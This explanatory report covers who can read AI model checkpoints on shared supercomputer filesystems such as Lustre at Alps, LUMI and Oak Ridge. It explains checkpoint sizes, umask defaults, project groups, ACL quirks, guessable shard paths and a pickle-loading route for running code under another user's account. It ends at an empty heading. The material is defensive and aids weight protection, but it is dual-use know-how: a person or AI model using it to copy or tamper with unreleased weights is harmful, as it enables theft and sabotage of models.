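# Who can read AI model checkpoints on shared supercomputer filesystems

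## Checkpoints and the shared filesystems they are written to

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the state of an AI training run. The training program writes one to disk at intervals so that, after a crash, the run can resume from the last save instead of starting over. Every checkpoint contains the model's weights, which are the numbers learned so far during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or train it further.

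Commercial laboratories mostly train AI models on single-purpose clusters, but universities and national AI programmes often use public supercomputers. Thousands of people from climate science, chemistry and other fields have accounts on such a machine, and they all share the same large filesystem. A model in training may be stored there for months before its release, and until then its secrecy depends on who can read its checkpoint files.

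### What a training run saves

Training is a loop. In each iteration the program runs a batch of text through the model, measures the error in the predictions, and works out for every weight how a small change would affect that error. This last quantity is the gradient, g. An optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust the weights. Most large runs use Adam or a close relative, which keeps two running averages for each weight w: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. In simplified form, one step is:

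m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m/√v

Here β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the influence of earlier steps on the averages decays, and η is the step size. A run that restarts from the weights alone loses the history stored in m and v. *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on trimming checkpoints layer by layer, warns of large spikes and noisy updates when this happens. The checkpoint therefore has to include this optimizer state as well.

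Number formats account for the rest of the size. In mixed-precision training, GPUs (the processors that do the heavy arithmetic) compute with 16-bit weights, which take 2 bytes each. The optimizer keeps a second copy of the weights in 32 bits, or 4 bytes each, because rounding would erase very small updates to the 16-bit copy. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 2 bytes per parameter (one weight) for the 16-bit weights and 12 for the 32-bit copy, m and v together, for a total of 14. That is just under a terabyte for a model with 70 billion parameters.

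| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB |
| m, average gradient | 4 | 280 GB |
| v, average squared gradient | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 14 | 980 GB |

Other sources give consistent figures, allowing for differences in what they count. *LLMTailor* puts a full checkpoint at no less than seven times the size of the 16-bit model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 840 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, which includes the three 32-bit rows but not the first row. For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* lists measured sizes of 2.3 TB for each full checkpoint and 329 GB for the 16-bit weights alone, again a factor of about seven.

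A thief needs only the 140 GB of 16-bit weights to run the model, and they fit on a cheap portable drive. Someone who wants to fine-tune the stolen model can start with fresh values of m and v. Restricting access to the model file alone would not protect the weights, because in the layout that *LLMTailor* describes, the optimizer file also holds a 32-bit copy of them beside the running averages. Rounding that copy to 16 bits recovers the model.

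Training runs save checkpoints often because failures are frequent and each one loses all the work since the last save. Han and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. On public supercomputers, the scheduler, which allocates computing time, also ends every job at a fixed limit, so even a run without faults has to save its state and queue again.

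The system that Han and colleagues built keeps some checkpoint data off shared storage, but the complete weights still end up there eventually. It holds frequent, small updates in the memory of each machine and of a neighbouring one. Because a power failure that takes out a whole rack wipes both, the system also sends full checkpoints at longer intervals to remote persistent storage, for which Han and colleagues give Lustre as an example.

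### One directory tree over many servers

A supercomputer consists of thousands of computers, called nodes. Users log in to a few of them and run jobs on the rest. A parallel filesystem spreads files over many storage servers but presents them as one directory tree, so a path such as /scratch/project/step_5000 leads to the same files on every node. Any machine that mounts the filesystem is called a client.

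Lustre, an open-source parallel filesystem, keeps metadata on metadata servers and file contents on object storage servers. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) describes metadata as basically what the listing command `ls` prints: the directory structure, file permissions and modification dates. According to Lustre Wiki's *Lustre Architecture for Admins*, when a program opens a file, the client first contacts a metadata server, which checks permissions and returns the file's layout, a record of which storage targets hold which pieces. The client then reads the pieces directly from the object storage servers, many at a time. Lustre can grow to tens of thousands of clients because file contents never pass through the metadata server.

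A checkpoint can be split twice on its way to disk. The training program splits it first, because a large model occupies many GPUs and each GPU worker, or rank, saves its own part of the state as a separate file, called a shard. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a study of how such runs write their checkpoints, reports a nearly constant volume per GPU across model sizes, so a larger model on more GPUs mostly means more shards. Lustre can then split each shard into chunks, 4 MiB by default, and spread them over several storage targets, a technique called striping.

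If 1,024 ranks each save an equal part of the 980 GB, each shard is about 957 MB. If the directory has a stripe count of four, Lustre splits each shard into about 230 chunks and spreads them over four targets. With the default stripe count of one, Lustre stores the whole shard on a single target.

*The Orion File System*, by Mohr, Leverman and Hanley, describes the storage for Frontier, the exascale supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Orion has 40 metadata servers, 450 object storage servers and 47,700 hard disks. By default, it keeps the first 256 KB of a file with the metadata, the part up to 8 MB on flash drives, and the rest on hard disk. A 957 MB shard would therefore be split across all three kinds of storage.

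Scattering the chunks does not protect the contents. Listing the directory shows 1,024 ordinary files, each with one owner and one set of permissions, and a standard copy command collects the chunks from wherever they are.

GPFS, which IBM now sells as Storage Scale, also presents a single directory tree, but it does not need a separate class of metadata servers. It stores file contents and metadata in blocks across a pool of shared disks, and the nodes use locks to coordinate access. The result looks much the same to users, who see a path, an owner, a group and a set of permissions.

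### Home, scratch and project space

Computing centres divide the directory tree into areas with different purposes. CSCS's *File Systems* covers Alps, the Swiss national machine, and LUMI's *Overview* covers LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland.

| Area | Alps | LUMI |
|---|---|---|
| Home: code, scripts, settings | One per user, 50 GB | One per user, 20 GB |
| Scratch: large, fast, temporary | One directory per user, 150 TB | One directory per project, 50 TB, up to 500 TB on request |
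| Project space: shared files | One directory per project ("Store"), size set by the project's request | One directory per project, 50 GB, up to 500 GB on request |

The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model do not fit in a home directory at either centre. On LUMI they are also too large for a standard-size project space, and the centre's documentation says to use project scratch for "input, output, or checkpoint data". CSCS likewise tells users to run jobs against scratch and to keep Store for results and shared datasets.

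On LUMI, a checkpoint on scratch is saved in a directory that belongs to the project. On Alps, a checkpoint on scratch is saved in one person's directory, while one on Store is saved in a directory tied to the project's Linux group (a named list of accounts), where every project member can read and write. The path a team on Alps chooses therefore affects who can access its checkpoints.

### The Apertus run on Alps

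The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, together with CSCS, released the open language model Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Two papers describe how the larger version was trained on a machine that many other scientists were using at the time: the technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), and the engineers' account, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026).

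Alps has 10,752 GPUs of the type the team used. The 70-billion-parameter run started on 2,048 of them, later grew to 4,096, and took roughly three months and 6 million GPU hours. The nodes formed their own cluster, Clariden, which CSCS could configure and update separately from the rest of the machine, but the storage was not separated in this way. According to CSCS's *Alps Storage*, the hard-disk Lustre system, Capstor, has 80 object storage servers and 6 metadata servers and provides both scratch and Store. Every Alps user has a scratch directory on Capstor, including those who work on weather models or chemistry.

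The training program saved a checkpoint every 250 iterations. At full scale, each iteration covered 16.8 million tokens (word fragments), and each GPU processed 723 tokens per second. Each iteration therefore took 5.7 seconds, and the program saved a checkpoint every 24 minutes, or about sixty a day.

The team derived the interval from the Young/Daly formula, which puts the best time between saves at about √(2CM), where C is the time one save takes and M is the mean time between failures. Hernández-Cano and colleagues give only rough values, a few seconds for C and a few hours for M. Five seconds and three hours would yield a save every five and a half minutes. Getting to 24 minutes takes a C of about a minute and an M of five hours, so the team either counted more than the visible delay in C or chose to save less often than the formula suggests.

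These checkpoints were probably larger than the Adam formula predicts, because Apertus used AdEMAMix, an optimizer that keeps one more running average than Adam. If the program stored that average in 32 bits like the others, each checkpoint took 18 bytes per parameter, or about 1.26 TB. Saving one every 250 iterations over the full run of 1.1 million would produce about 4,400 checkpoints, totaling 5.5 petabytes. The standard scratch quota of 150 TB would hold only 119 of them. A team with that quota would therefore have to delete old checkpoints or move them elsewhere during the run, and each move would put the weights in another location.

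CSCS's *Machine learning platform* shows that the default scratch directory on Clariden is on a smaller flash system. The Apertus team sent its checkpoints to the hard-disk tier instead, because saving them produces long sequential writes, which hard disks handle well. The team wrote them asynchronously, with a background process moving the data to disk while training continued, but Coles and colleagues still measured a small dip in training speed during each write.

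The shared filesystem caused trouble for both the project and other users. Early in the run, training speed varied between jobs with identical settings. After other fixes, the engineers traced most of the remaining variation to unrelated workloads on the filesystem. They moved the training data and caches to flash storage, which steadied the run. Earlier, the project's preparation of its text data had loaded the storage so heavily that other users had trouble with it. Other users' jobs and the model's checkpoints depended on the same servers and were separated only by access rules, but contention for storage does not mean that users could open each other's files.

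The checkpoints also had many legitimate readers. Every restart read a checkpoint back, and a second cluster, Bristen, ran evaluations of the model. During reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the software at first loaded the 150 GB model separately on every GPU, which meant thousands of simultaneous reads of the same files. The engineers then had one process read the model and pass it on over the network. Coles and colleagues hope to replace the "ad-hoc directory structures" used for the large numbers of checkpoints that parallel post-training experiments produced. Permissions on such directories also tend to be set case by case.

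### Other models on shared machines

Other projects besides Apertus have trained models on shared supercomputers. LUMI's *Scaling the pre-training of large language models of >100B parameters* names two that used LUMI: OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, and Poro, from the Finnish company Silo AI and the research groups TurkuNLP and HPLT. The post describes tests of a 140-billion-parameter model, which it places near the upper end of what teams were training there. By the Adam formula, a model of that size has 280 GB of weights and each checkpoint takes almost 2 TB, so LUMI's standard 50 TB of project scratch holds about 25 checkpoints.

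BLOOM had dedicated computing resources but shared storage, much as Apertus did three years later. It trained from March to July 2022 on 384 GPUs of the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. Hugging Face describes the network between those GPUs as a fully dedicated subnet and the disk system as "GPFS shared with other nodes and users".

All of these were open projects whose teams planned to publish the weights. A model that its owners wanted to keep secret would be stored on the same disks under the same rules. An outsider could read one of its shards if the file's permissions let every account on the machine read it, if a project group or access list includes someone the team has forgotten, if a person or program has root (administrator) rights, or if a second copy has looser settings.

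## File modes, default masks and project groups

Every file on a Unix system has an owner, a group and nine permission bits. Together with the same settings on the directories above it, these determine which ordinary users can read a checkpoint. NERSC's *Unix File Permissions*, a guide from a US Department of Energy computing centre in California, explains the bits using the output of `ls -l`, where a checkpoint shard might appear as `-rw-r-----`. The first dash marks an ordinary file; a directory would have a `d`. The other nine characters show, in sets of three, what the owner, members of the file's group and every other account that can log in to the machine may do. The letter `r` stands for read, `w` for write and `x` for execute. The owner of this shard can read and change it, group members can only read it, and other users can do neither.

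Administrators usually write the permission bits as a number, called the file's mode. Read counts as 4, write as 2 and execute as 1, so `rw-r-----` becomes 640.

### How a new checkpoint file gets its mode

Suppose Anna, a member of a project called bigmodel, starts a training run, and one of its ranks saves a shard. The program asks the operating system to create a file with a particular mode. For data files this is nearly always 666, which on its own would let every user on the machine read and overwrite the file. Programs conventionally request these broad permissions and rely on the user's settings to remove some of them.

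The setting that does this is the umask, a number that each process inherits from the process that started it. Wherever the umask has a 1 in binary, the operating system clears that bit from the requested mode. With a umask of 027:

requested mode 666 = 110 110 110

umask 027 = 000 010 111

resulting mode 640 = 110 100 000

Subtracting the mask often gives the same answer, but here 666 minus 027 in octal is 637, which would give outsiders full access. Directories start from 777 because nobody can reach a directory's contents without execute permission.

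| Umask | New file | New directory | Who can read the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 022 | 644, `rw-r--r--` | 755 | Every account on the machine |
| 002 | 664, `rw-rw-r--` | 775 | Every account, and group members can also change it |
| 007 | 660, `rw-rw----` | 770 | The owner and the group, who can both change it |
| 077 | 600, `rw-------` | 700 | The owner only |

The last column assumes that the directories above the file let the reader through, which is often not the case.

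Setting a stricter umask partway through a run doesn't change the permissions of checkpoints already on disk, because the umask only affects new files. NSC's *Who can access my files?*, written for users of the Swedish supercomputer Tetralith, notes that a umask line in the shell's startup file takes effect only at the next login. A job that is already running keeps its old umask and writes files with the old mode until it restarts. According to NERSC, its default umask of 007 is set in a startup file that the shell reads after `.bashrc`, so it overrides any value a user sets in `.bashrc`.

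The new file's owner is the account that runs the process, and its group is normally that account's default group. The same mode can therefore open a file to very different numbers of people. At NERSC each user's default group has the same name as the user, so a 660 file is in effect private. W&M HPC's *Sharing files* describes a tradition at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, of choosing the default group by affiliation, such as one group for mathematics undergraduates. If one of those students saved a checkpoint with mode 660, all the other mathematics undergraduates on the system would pass the group check.

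Project directories usually use the setgid bit to override the default group. New files in such a directory inherit its group, and new subdirectories inherit both the group and the bit. If Anna's job writes to a setgid directory that belongs to the bigmodel group, each shard belongs to bigmodel from the start. Under a umask of 002 or 007, every member of the project can read and overwrite it. PDC's *Klemming*, which documents the Lustre filesystem at KTH in Stockholm, gives an accounting reason for this. PDC measures disk usage by group, with one group per project, so a file with the wrong group counts against the wrong allocation.

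Setgid acts only when a program creates a file. A checkpoint that Anna moves in from another directory keeps its old group, and PDC asks users to correct this with the `fixgroup` command. PDC also occasionally sweeps project directories and gives every file the project's group. This keeps the accounting correct, but it can widen access to a checkpoint. If Anna had given her shards mode 660 and a group of three colleagues, the next sweep would open them to the whole project.

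### Savers that set their own mode

All this assumes that the training software requests the usual permission mode and does not change it afterwards. PyTorch, the library on which most large training runs are built, works this way. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.distributed.checkpoint.filesystem*, each rank opens its shard and creates missing directories with Python's ordinary calls, neither of which specifies a permission mode. The simpler function `torch.save` also passes only a file name to PyTorch's file writer. The Rust code for Safetensors, a file format that many projects use to publish weights, likewise calls the language's standard file-creation function without specifying a mode.

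Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training very large models, probably behaves the same way. NVIDIA's *dist_checkpointing package* describes its checkpoint format as built on PyTorch's, and NVIDIA's background checkpoint saver imports PyTorch's file writer. With all of these tools, the umask determines the permissions of checkpoint files. Security guidance from OpenStack, an open-source cloud project, warns that on some systems the umask is too permissive for sensitive files written from Python.

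The exceptions mostly come from atomic saves, which write a checkpoint to a temporary file and rename it once it is complete. This prevents a job that dies during a save from leaving half a checkpoint under the name of a good one. Python creates such temporary files with mode 600. A bug discussion on Launchpad (2023) traces this to a fixed value in Python's source code and notes that it is an intentional security feature. Renaming a file does not change its mode, so only its owner can read the finished checkpoint, whatever the umask.

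Users tend to report this as a bug. Lightrun's *Checkpoint handler save files with wrong permissions* (2021) reproduces a complaint about PyTorch-Ignite, a library of training tools. The reporter's team ran its programs as root inside containers. Checkpoints saved with `torch.save` had mode `rw-r--r--`, but those saved with Ignite had mode `rw-------`, so only root could open them. The maintainers agreed to fix it. In version 0.4.9, PyTorch-Ignite finishes each atomic save by adding read permission for the group and everyone else, regardless of the umask. A user who has set a umask of 077 to keep files private therefore gets a checkpoint with mode 644.

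PyTorch Lightning, another widely used training library, had the same problem but ended up with a better fix. *Add atomic save to checkpoint routine* (corwinjoy, 2024) made its checkpoint saves atomic. A user later noticed that new checkpoints had mode 600 instead of 644 and suspected the change was unintended. The cause was in fsspec, the file-handling library the new routine used. The release notes for fsspec 2025.5.0 list a fix, and the later code moves the temporary file into place, then gives it the mode that the umask would have produced. Until teams upgraded, the same training script under the same umask could leave a private checkpoint on one machine and a world-readable one on another, depending on the library versions installed.

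One program can also use both methods for different parts of a checkpoint. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.train.checkpoint*, from the software behind the OLMo models, writes the weights, optimizer state and trainer state with default modes, but writes a small file called `.metadata.json` through a Python temporary file. Under a umask of 022, an outsider who can reach the directory could read all the weights but not this file, which holds little more than the software version and a flag for temporary checkpoints.

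Other code in the same process can also affect a checkpoint's mode, because all the threads of a process share one umask. chriskuehl (2023) reported in *filelock 3.10.0 changes umask to 0 in multithreaded processes* that this Python library for locking files had begun temporarily setting the umask to 0. Files that other threads created during that time got mode `rw-rw-rw-`. PyTorch's saver can write shards from several threads at once, so a checkpoint could in principle get the same mode by chance.

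NSC warns that unpacking a tar archive or running `rsync -a` can override the umask, because these tools try to restore the files' earlier permissions. A half-trained model copied from another centre may therefore keep the permissions it had there. Running `ls -l` on a finished checkpoint is a better test of its permissions than looking up the umask.

### The directories above the file

To open `/scratch/bigmodel/anna/run1/step5000/__0_0.distcp`, a process needs read permission on the file and execute permission on every directory in the path. Read permission on a directory lets a user list the names inside, while execute permission lets them reach what is below it. A user who lacks execute permission on any one directory cannot reach anything below it, whatever the modes further down.

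Many centres protect files by restricting access to the directories above them. LRZ's *Parallel File System (GPFS)* describes the storage of two clusters at the University of Augsburg in Bavaria. The default umask there is 022, so new files have mode 644, which appears to let every user read them. But each user's top directory has mode 750 and belongs to a group whose only member is that user, so no other ordinary user can reach the files inside. The documentation calls these directories "gatekeepers". NSC has a looser umask, 002, which makes new files group-writable, and protects them with a personal directory of mode 700. UCR HPCC's *File Permission Advice*, from the University of California, Riverside, recommends focusing on the permissions of a few parent directories because that gives the most protection for the least effort.

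One command can undo this arrangement. Suppose Anna's run has saved 200 checkpoints of 1,024 shards each, all with mode 644, below a personal directory with mode 700. She wants a colleague from another project to look at a plot, so she changes the personal directory to 755. If the directories above it also let outsiders through, every account on the machine can now read about 205,000 shards. The shards' own modes haven't changed, so a listing of the checkpoint directory looks the same as before.

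NAISS's *Storage*, the documentation for Sweden's newer national machine, Arrhenius, warns that users who open a personal area so that other project members can read it may also let them change and delete the files inside. Those files may already be group-writable unless the user has changed both the umask and the modes of existing files.

Moving a checkpoint can also expose it. When a user moves a directory from a personal area to a shared one, the files keep their modes, but the closed parent directory no longer protects them. If their mode is 664, the whole project can now read and write files that only the owner could reach before.

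A halfway measure is to give outsiders execute permission on a directory but not read permission, so that they can open a file inside only if they already know its name. This works for a folder with a long random name, but checkpoint names are easy to guess. OLMo-core names its directories `step` followed by the step number, and PyTorch names each shard after its rank and a counter, starting with `__0_0.distcp`. If a run saves every 250 iterations, as Apertus did, a short script could try every likely path.

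### What the centres set by default

The default settings of large centres differ in detail, but most of them put the outer boundary at the project.

OLCF's *Data Storage and Transfers* describes the three kinds of work directory that each project gets on Oak Ridge's Orion filesystem. Member Work has mode 700 and is for one person. Project Work has mode 770 and is for the whole project. World Work has mode 775, so any user of the system can enter it and read files whose modes allow it. According to OLCF, users share data by putting it in the right directory. A job script with `world-shared` in its output path and a umask of 022 could therefore expose a model by accident, letting every Orion user who can reach World Work copy it.

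OLCF restricts access more tightly for sensitive projects. Those under export control get no World Work directory. For projects that may involve health records or arms-export rules, OLCF keeps separate filesystems and automatically resets home directories to mode 700 if a user changes the mode. Even in ordinary projects, members cannot change the mode of the top-level directory in Project Home, the small area for long-term files, because root owns that directory.

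CSC, Finland's national computing centre, takes the opposite approach. CSC's *Roihu disk areas* describes its current national system, where the only personal directory is a 15 GiB home directory. Anything larger has to go into project directories, where all members can read, write and execute every new file by default. CSC suggests giving each user a subdirectory to keep files organised, but recommends leaving group access on so that colleagues can reach the data during long vacations. A team that wants to restrict access to a subdirectory has to do so itself with `chmod`.

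| Centre | Personal area | Shared project area | Beyond the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLCF (Orion) | 700, owner only | 770, all members | World Work, 775, any user |
| CSC (Roihu) | Home directory only | All members read and write new files | Separate dataset area, readable by chosen projects |
| NSC (Tetralith) | 700, owner only | All members read, change and delete | Closed by default |
| NAISS (Arrhenius) | Owner only | All members read, change and delete | Closed by default |
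| LRZ wiki (Augsburg) | 750, but the group has one member | All members read, change and delete | Closed by default |
| Livermore Computing | Home directory for the owner only | Owner and group | Only with a written exemption |

The two Swedish systems and Augsburg fall between Oak Ridge and CSC in how they treat a person's own work. By default, their personal areas are closed and their shared areas are wide open, so who can read a checkpoint depends on which area the user's job script saves it to. At Augsburg, access control lists govern the shared directories, and the mode that `ls` prints there does not indicate who can read a file.

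Most of these settings are defaults that users can change, and some do. NREL's *Data Security Best Practices* (2023), from a US renewable energy laboratory, strongly advises against setting home or scratch directories to mode 777. NASA NCCS's *User Directory Permissions* gives users a command to find their world-writable directories and warns that others could delete the contents by accident or on purpose. The Augsburg clusters forbid world-writable home and scratch directories, and users who create one get a formal warning. These notices suggest that the problem does occur, but they mainly concern deletion and tampering. A directory with mode 755, which lets other users read a checkpoint but not write to it, would not break the rules at NREL or Augsburg.

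In a September 2020 bulletin, Livermore Computing, the computing centre of a US nuclear weapons laboratory, announced that it would monitor a list of directories, including some on its Lustre filesystems, and remove any permissions for users other than the owner and group unless the user had a written exemption. In its example, a scratch directory with mode 755 is reset to 750. An earlier bulletin had already banned world access to user directories, and the new one also requires that only the owner have access to a home directory. Other users could still copy files after a user opens a directory and before the centre closes it, and they would keep those copies. The bulletin does not give the length of this interval.

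### How often users change the default

Walker (2010), in *A Distributed File System for a Wide-Area High Performance Computing Infrastructure*, examined the scratch directories of 1,964 users on a cluster at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). TACC had set every user's umask to 077, so a directory was open to a group only if its owner had deliberately changed its permissions. One user had given their group read and write access.

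Walker concluded that computational scientists share few files while they prepare and run simulations. The result also suggests that users leave defaults alone, which would keep new files private at a centre with a umask of 077 but give other users read permission at one with 022. Walker chose the Texas cluster because its default was strict. At centres with looser settings, an open directory might reflect a choice or the default, and the modes alone cannot show which.

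This count is weak evidence about today's machines. It covers one cluster and includes only combined read and write access, so the number of users who had allowed reading alone is unknown. It is also old and may well predate the paper by several years. All the files in that scratch space totaled 864 GB, less than a single full checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model. Teams that train such models also have more reason to share files than a scientist running a simulation alone, because several people restart the run, evaluate the checkpoints and fine-tune them. No newer count for a supercomputer appears to have been published. Livermore's monitoring must find open directories, but its bulletins do not give the number.

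### Who belongs to the project group

If personal directories stay closed and the checkpoints sit in a shared one, who can read them depends on who is in the project group. Computing centres mostly leave that decision to the principal investigator (PI), the researcher who applied for the computing time. At NERSC, the PI, the PI's proxies and project managers can add and remove members through a web portal. NAISS says it has authorised the PI to decide who belongs to the project.

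The PI can usually read everything in the project directory, including files whose modes deny access. On Arrhenius, the PI or a proxy can ask NAISS for help reading, deleting or taking ownership of any file there. PDC will change permissions that stand in the way if the PI asks. NERSC gives PIs a tool that makes all the files in a project directory group-readable at once, which would override a 600 mode set by a member. NAISS says the PI's control over files concerns only "the rights to store and organize bits and bytes on disk", not intellectual property. That distinction does little to protect an unreleased model, because anyone who can read the bytes has the weights. The Swedish rules exempt home directories, but those are too small for a large checkpoint.

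Project membership also tends to give people more access than any one task requires. Suppose bigmodel invites an outside partner to run a safety evaluation on a single checkpoint. NSC notes that its users can share files directly only with people who have accounts on its machines, so the partner needs one. At Augsburg, users can get into another group's directory only by applying to join the project. Once the partner is a member, the default settings give it access to all the shared checkpoints and the training data and scripts stored beside them. A student who joins for one semester to write plotting code gets the same access.

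One way to avoid this is to create a smaller group. In NERSC's example, the user elvis wants to share data with jimi but not with the rest of their project, so the PI creates a group containing only the two of them. A training team could do the same for the few people who need the weights and put the checkpoints in a setgid directory with mode 770 that belongs to the smaller group. On PDC's system, however, the periodic sweep would reset the files' group to the full project group. Where the filesystem supports access control lists, a team can also grant access to individual users.

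People who work on several projects can expose one project's files to another. CSC's documentation shows a user with two projects and access to two separate scratch directories. On a standard Linux system, a process has all the groups of the user who runs it, regardless of which project is billed for the job. If one of Anna's colleagues also belongs to a chemistry project and runs a faulty or malicious script from that project, the script can read bigmodel's checkpoints. The colleague could also copy a checkpoint into the chemistry project's directory. The colleague would own the copy and set its mode, and Anna couldn't change it. In a group of 50, any member who can read a file can share it this way, so the permission bits on the original don't fully control who can read the data.

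Removing someone from a project group may not end their access at once, because Linux sets up a user's groups at login. A session or job that started before the removal can keep the old groups until it ends, unless the file server looks up memberships itself, as Lustre's can. NAISS mentions a similar delay for new members, who may have to log out and back in before they can enter a project directory. Once all of a former member's sessions and jobs have ended, they can no longer get through the project's closed top directory, even to reach files they still own. NAISS does not delete those files automatically and leaves the PI to decide what to keep.

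A busy PI can leave last year's students on the project's member list, and none of the centres' pages describes a routine check of whether members still need access.

Members also keep access to the directory for a while after a project ends. On Arrhenius, they can use it normally for 30 days, then read and delete files but not write new ones for another 30. NAISS then hides the data and deletes it about a month later. Members can therefore copy checkpoints for up to 60 days after the official end. At PDC, a later project by the same PI can inherit the directory. Unless someone clears it out first, people who joined after the training run will find the old checkpoints there and may be able to read them.

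### Members who can also write

With a umask of 002 or 007, or with CSC's defaults, project members can change a checkpoint as well as read it. The most likely damage is accidental, such as a clean-up script that deletes the wrong directory. A member could also alter the weights on purpose. Training would then resume from the altered model at the next restart, and the team might not notice a small change.

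Write access can also let a project member read other people's private files. PyTorch's checkpoints contain data in Python's pickle format, which can include code that Python runs when a program loads the file. NVIDIA's background saver has an automated warning about this next to the line that imports pickle. PyTorch has a safe loading mode that accepts only plain data, but OLMo-core turns it off when it reads the trainer's saved state. If a project member replaces that file with a doctored one, the member's code runs under Anna's account the next time she resumes the run. It can read her mode 700 directories and the checkpoints of every other project she belongs to.

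A umask of 022 prevents the simplest version of this by giving new files mode 644, which lets group members read but not overwrite them. NSC recommends this value to users who want to share files without letting others change them. But a user who has write permission on a directory can delete or rename what is in it, whoever owns the files. If Anna's `step5000` directory sits directly inside a shared directory with mode 770, another member can rename it and put a different `step5000` in its place. The project can set the sticky bit on the shared directory to stop members from renaming or deleting each other's files. NERSC notes that people sometimes call setgid the sticky bit too, although the two are unrelated, so it helps to check which one a directory has.

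## Access control lists and enforced limits on sharing

The nine permission bits can set permissions for only one group per file. If Anna wants Ravi, an evaluator at another institute, to read one checkpoint, she could ask for a new group or have him join bigmodel. An access control list (ACL) lets her give him access without doing either. It adds entries to a file or directory, each naming a user or group and its read, write and execute permissions. Ravi needs an account on the machine but no project membership, and on many systems Anna can add him without asking anyone. PDC gives users of its Lustre filesystem the command for adding these entries.

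Lustre uses POSIX ACLs, which follow the last draft of a Unix standard that lost its sponsorship in 1998. According to Lustre Wiki's *Setting up Lustre Security*, they are on by default. Administrators can switch them off at the metadata server, but only for the whole filesystem, not for a single sensitive project.

### How Lustre checks a list

Anna's shard has mode 640 and belongs to the bigmodel group. She runs `setfacl -m u:ravi:r` on it, which adds a read entry for Ravi. When a process asks to read the file, the system goes through the entries in a fixed order, which Grünbacher (2002), in *acl(5)*, the Linux manual page on the subject, sets out:

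1. If the process runs as the file's owner, the owner's entry decides.
2. Otherwise, if an entry names the user, that entry decides, within the limits of the mask.
3. Otherwise, if the user belongs to the file's group or to any group on the list, at least one of those group entries must grant the permission, again within the mask.
4. Otherwise, the entry for "other" decides.

The check stops at the first step that applies. If Ravi has an entry without read permission, he cannot read the file, even if his groups or all other accounts on the machine can. Anna could therefore block one person by adding an entry that grants no permissions. Blocking a group this way is less reliable, and *acl(5)* calls it bad practice. Some helper programs let an ordinary process drop its group memberships, and a process that has dropped the blocked group moves on to step 4, where it may be granted access.

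The mask sets the maximum permissions that named users and all groups, including the file's own group, can have. It does not affect the owner or "other". `setfacl` normally sets the mask to the union of the permissions it limits, so at first it removes none of them. But `ls -l` prints the mask in place of the group's permissions, with a plus sign at the end to show that there is a longer list. *File and Directory Access Control List (ACL)*, a guide from the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, gives an example in which a user grants one other person read access to a private file with mode 600. `ls -l` then prints `-rw-r-----+`, which looks as if the whole group could read the file. The group still has no access, but only `getfacl`, which prints the full list, shows this.

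### A disabled entry that comes back

The mask also changes what `chmod` does. On a file with a longer list, the middle digit of the mode sets the mask instead of the group's own entry. Suppose Ravi finishes his evaluation and Anna closes the shard with `chmod 600`. A month later a colleague in bigmodel needs the file, so Anna restores group read with `chmod 640`.

| Entry | After the grant | After `chmod 600` | After `chmod 640` |
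|---|---|---|---|
| Owner (Anna) | `rw-` | `rw-` | `rw-` |
| Ravi | `r--` | `r--`, no effect | `r--` |
| Group (bigmodel) | `r--` | `r--`, no effect | `r--` |
| Mask | `r--` | `---` | `r--` |
| Other | `---` | `---` | `---` |
| What `ls -l` prints | `-rw-r-----+` | `-rw-------+` | `-rw-r-----+` |

Ravi can read the shard again, although Anna meant to give access only to her own project. While the file was closed to him, the plus sign was the only indication of his entry in the listing. Adding a colleague with `setfacl` instead would also have restored his access, because the command recalculates the mask from all the entries, including Ravi's.

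This behaviour is deliberate. In a 2003 paper, Grünbacher, who helped design and write the Linux version, calls preserving the entries an important feature. For example, a compiler can create a program file with restricted permissions and mark it executable later, and the right people will then have access. Older programs without ACL support also cannot grant more than the mask allows. But to end Ravi's access, Anna has to delete his entry with `setfacl -x u:ravi` or remove the whole list with `setfacl -b`, rather than use `chmod`.

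Moving the file doesn't delete the entry either. The `mv` command always keeps a file's ACL, while `cp` keeps it only with `-p`. If Anna moves a checkpoint from scratch to project space, Ravi's entry stays on its list and still gives him access if he can reach the new directory.

### Default lists and the umask

For a run that saves a thousand shards every half hour, Anna can give the run's directory a default ACL, which new files and subdirectories inherit, rather than adding an entry to each shard. CSCS warns its users that a recursive `setfacl` only covers existing files, and points them to a default ACL for later ones.

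If a directory has a default ACL, the system ignores the umask for anything created inside it. A new file inherits that list, minus any permissions the program did not request. PyTorch requests mode 666, so its files keep every read permission on the list.

Take a directory with mode 755 that Anna made before she tightened her umask to 077. She runs `setfacl -d -m u:ravi:rx` on it. Her command mentions only Ravi, but a default ACL needs entries for the owner, the group and "other" as well, and Linux copies the missing ones from the directory's current permissions. "Other" therefore gets `r-x`. The next shard comes out like this:

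- Without the default ACL, mode 666 under a umask of 077 gives 600, and only Anna can read the shard.
- With it, the shard appears as `-rw-r--r--+`, and every account that can reach the directory can read it.

CSCS's example default ACL has the same `r-x` entry for "other". Anna can avoid the problem by giving that entry no permissions in the same command.

If a library creates a checkpoint with mode 600, as Python does for temporary files, the file inherits Ravi's entry but its mask is empty, so he cannot read it. If the library then adds group read permission, as PyTorch-Ignite does, the mask changes too, and every user and group whose inherited entry allows reading can read the file.

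Removing Ravi from the default ACL affects only future files. Shards the run has already saved still have him on their ACLs, and the default ACLs of existing subdirectories would still add him to new files there. Anna has to remove both sets of entries recursively. Withdrawing his execute permission on a directory above them is faster, but the entries stay on the files and can take effect again later.

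### Removing someone can give them more access

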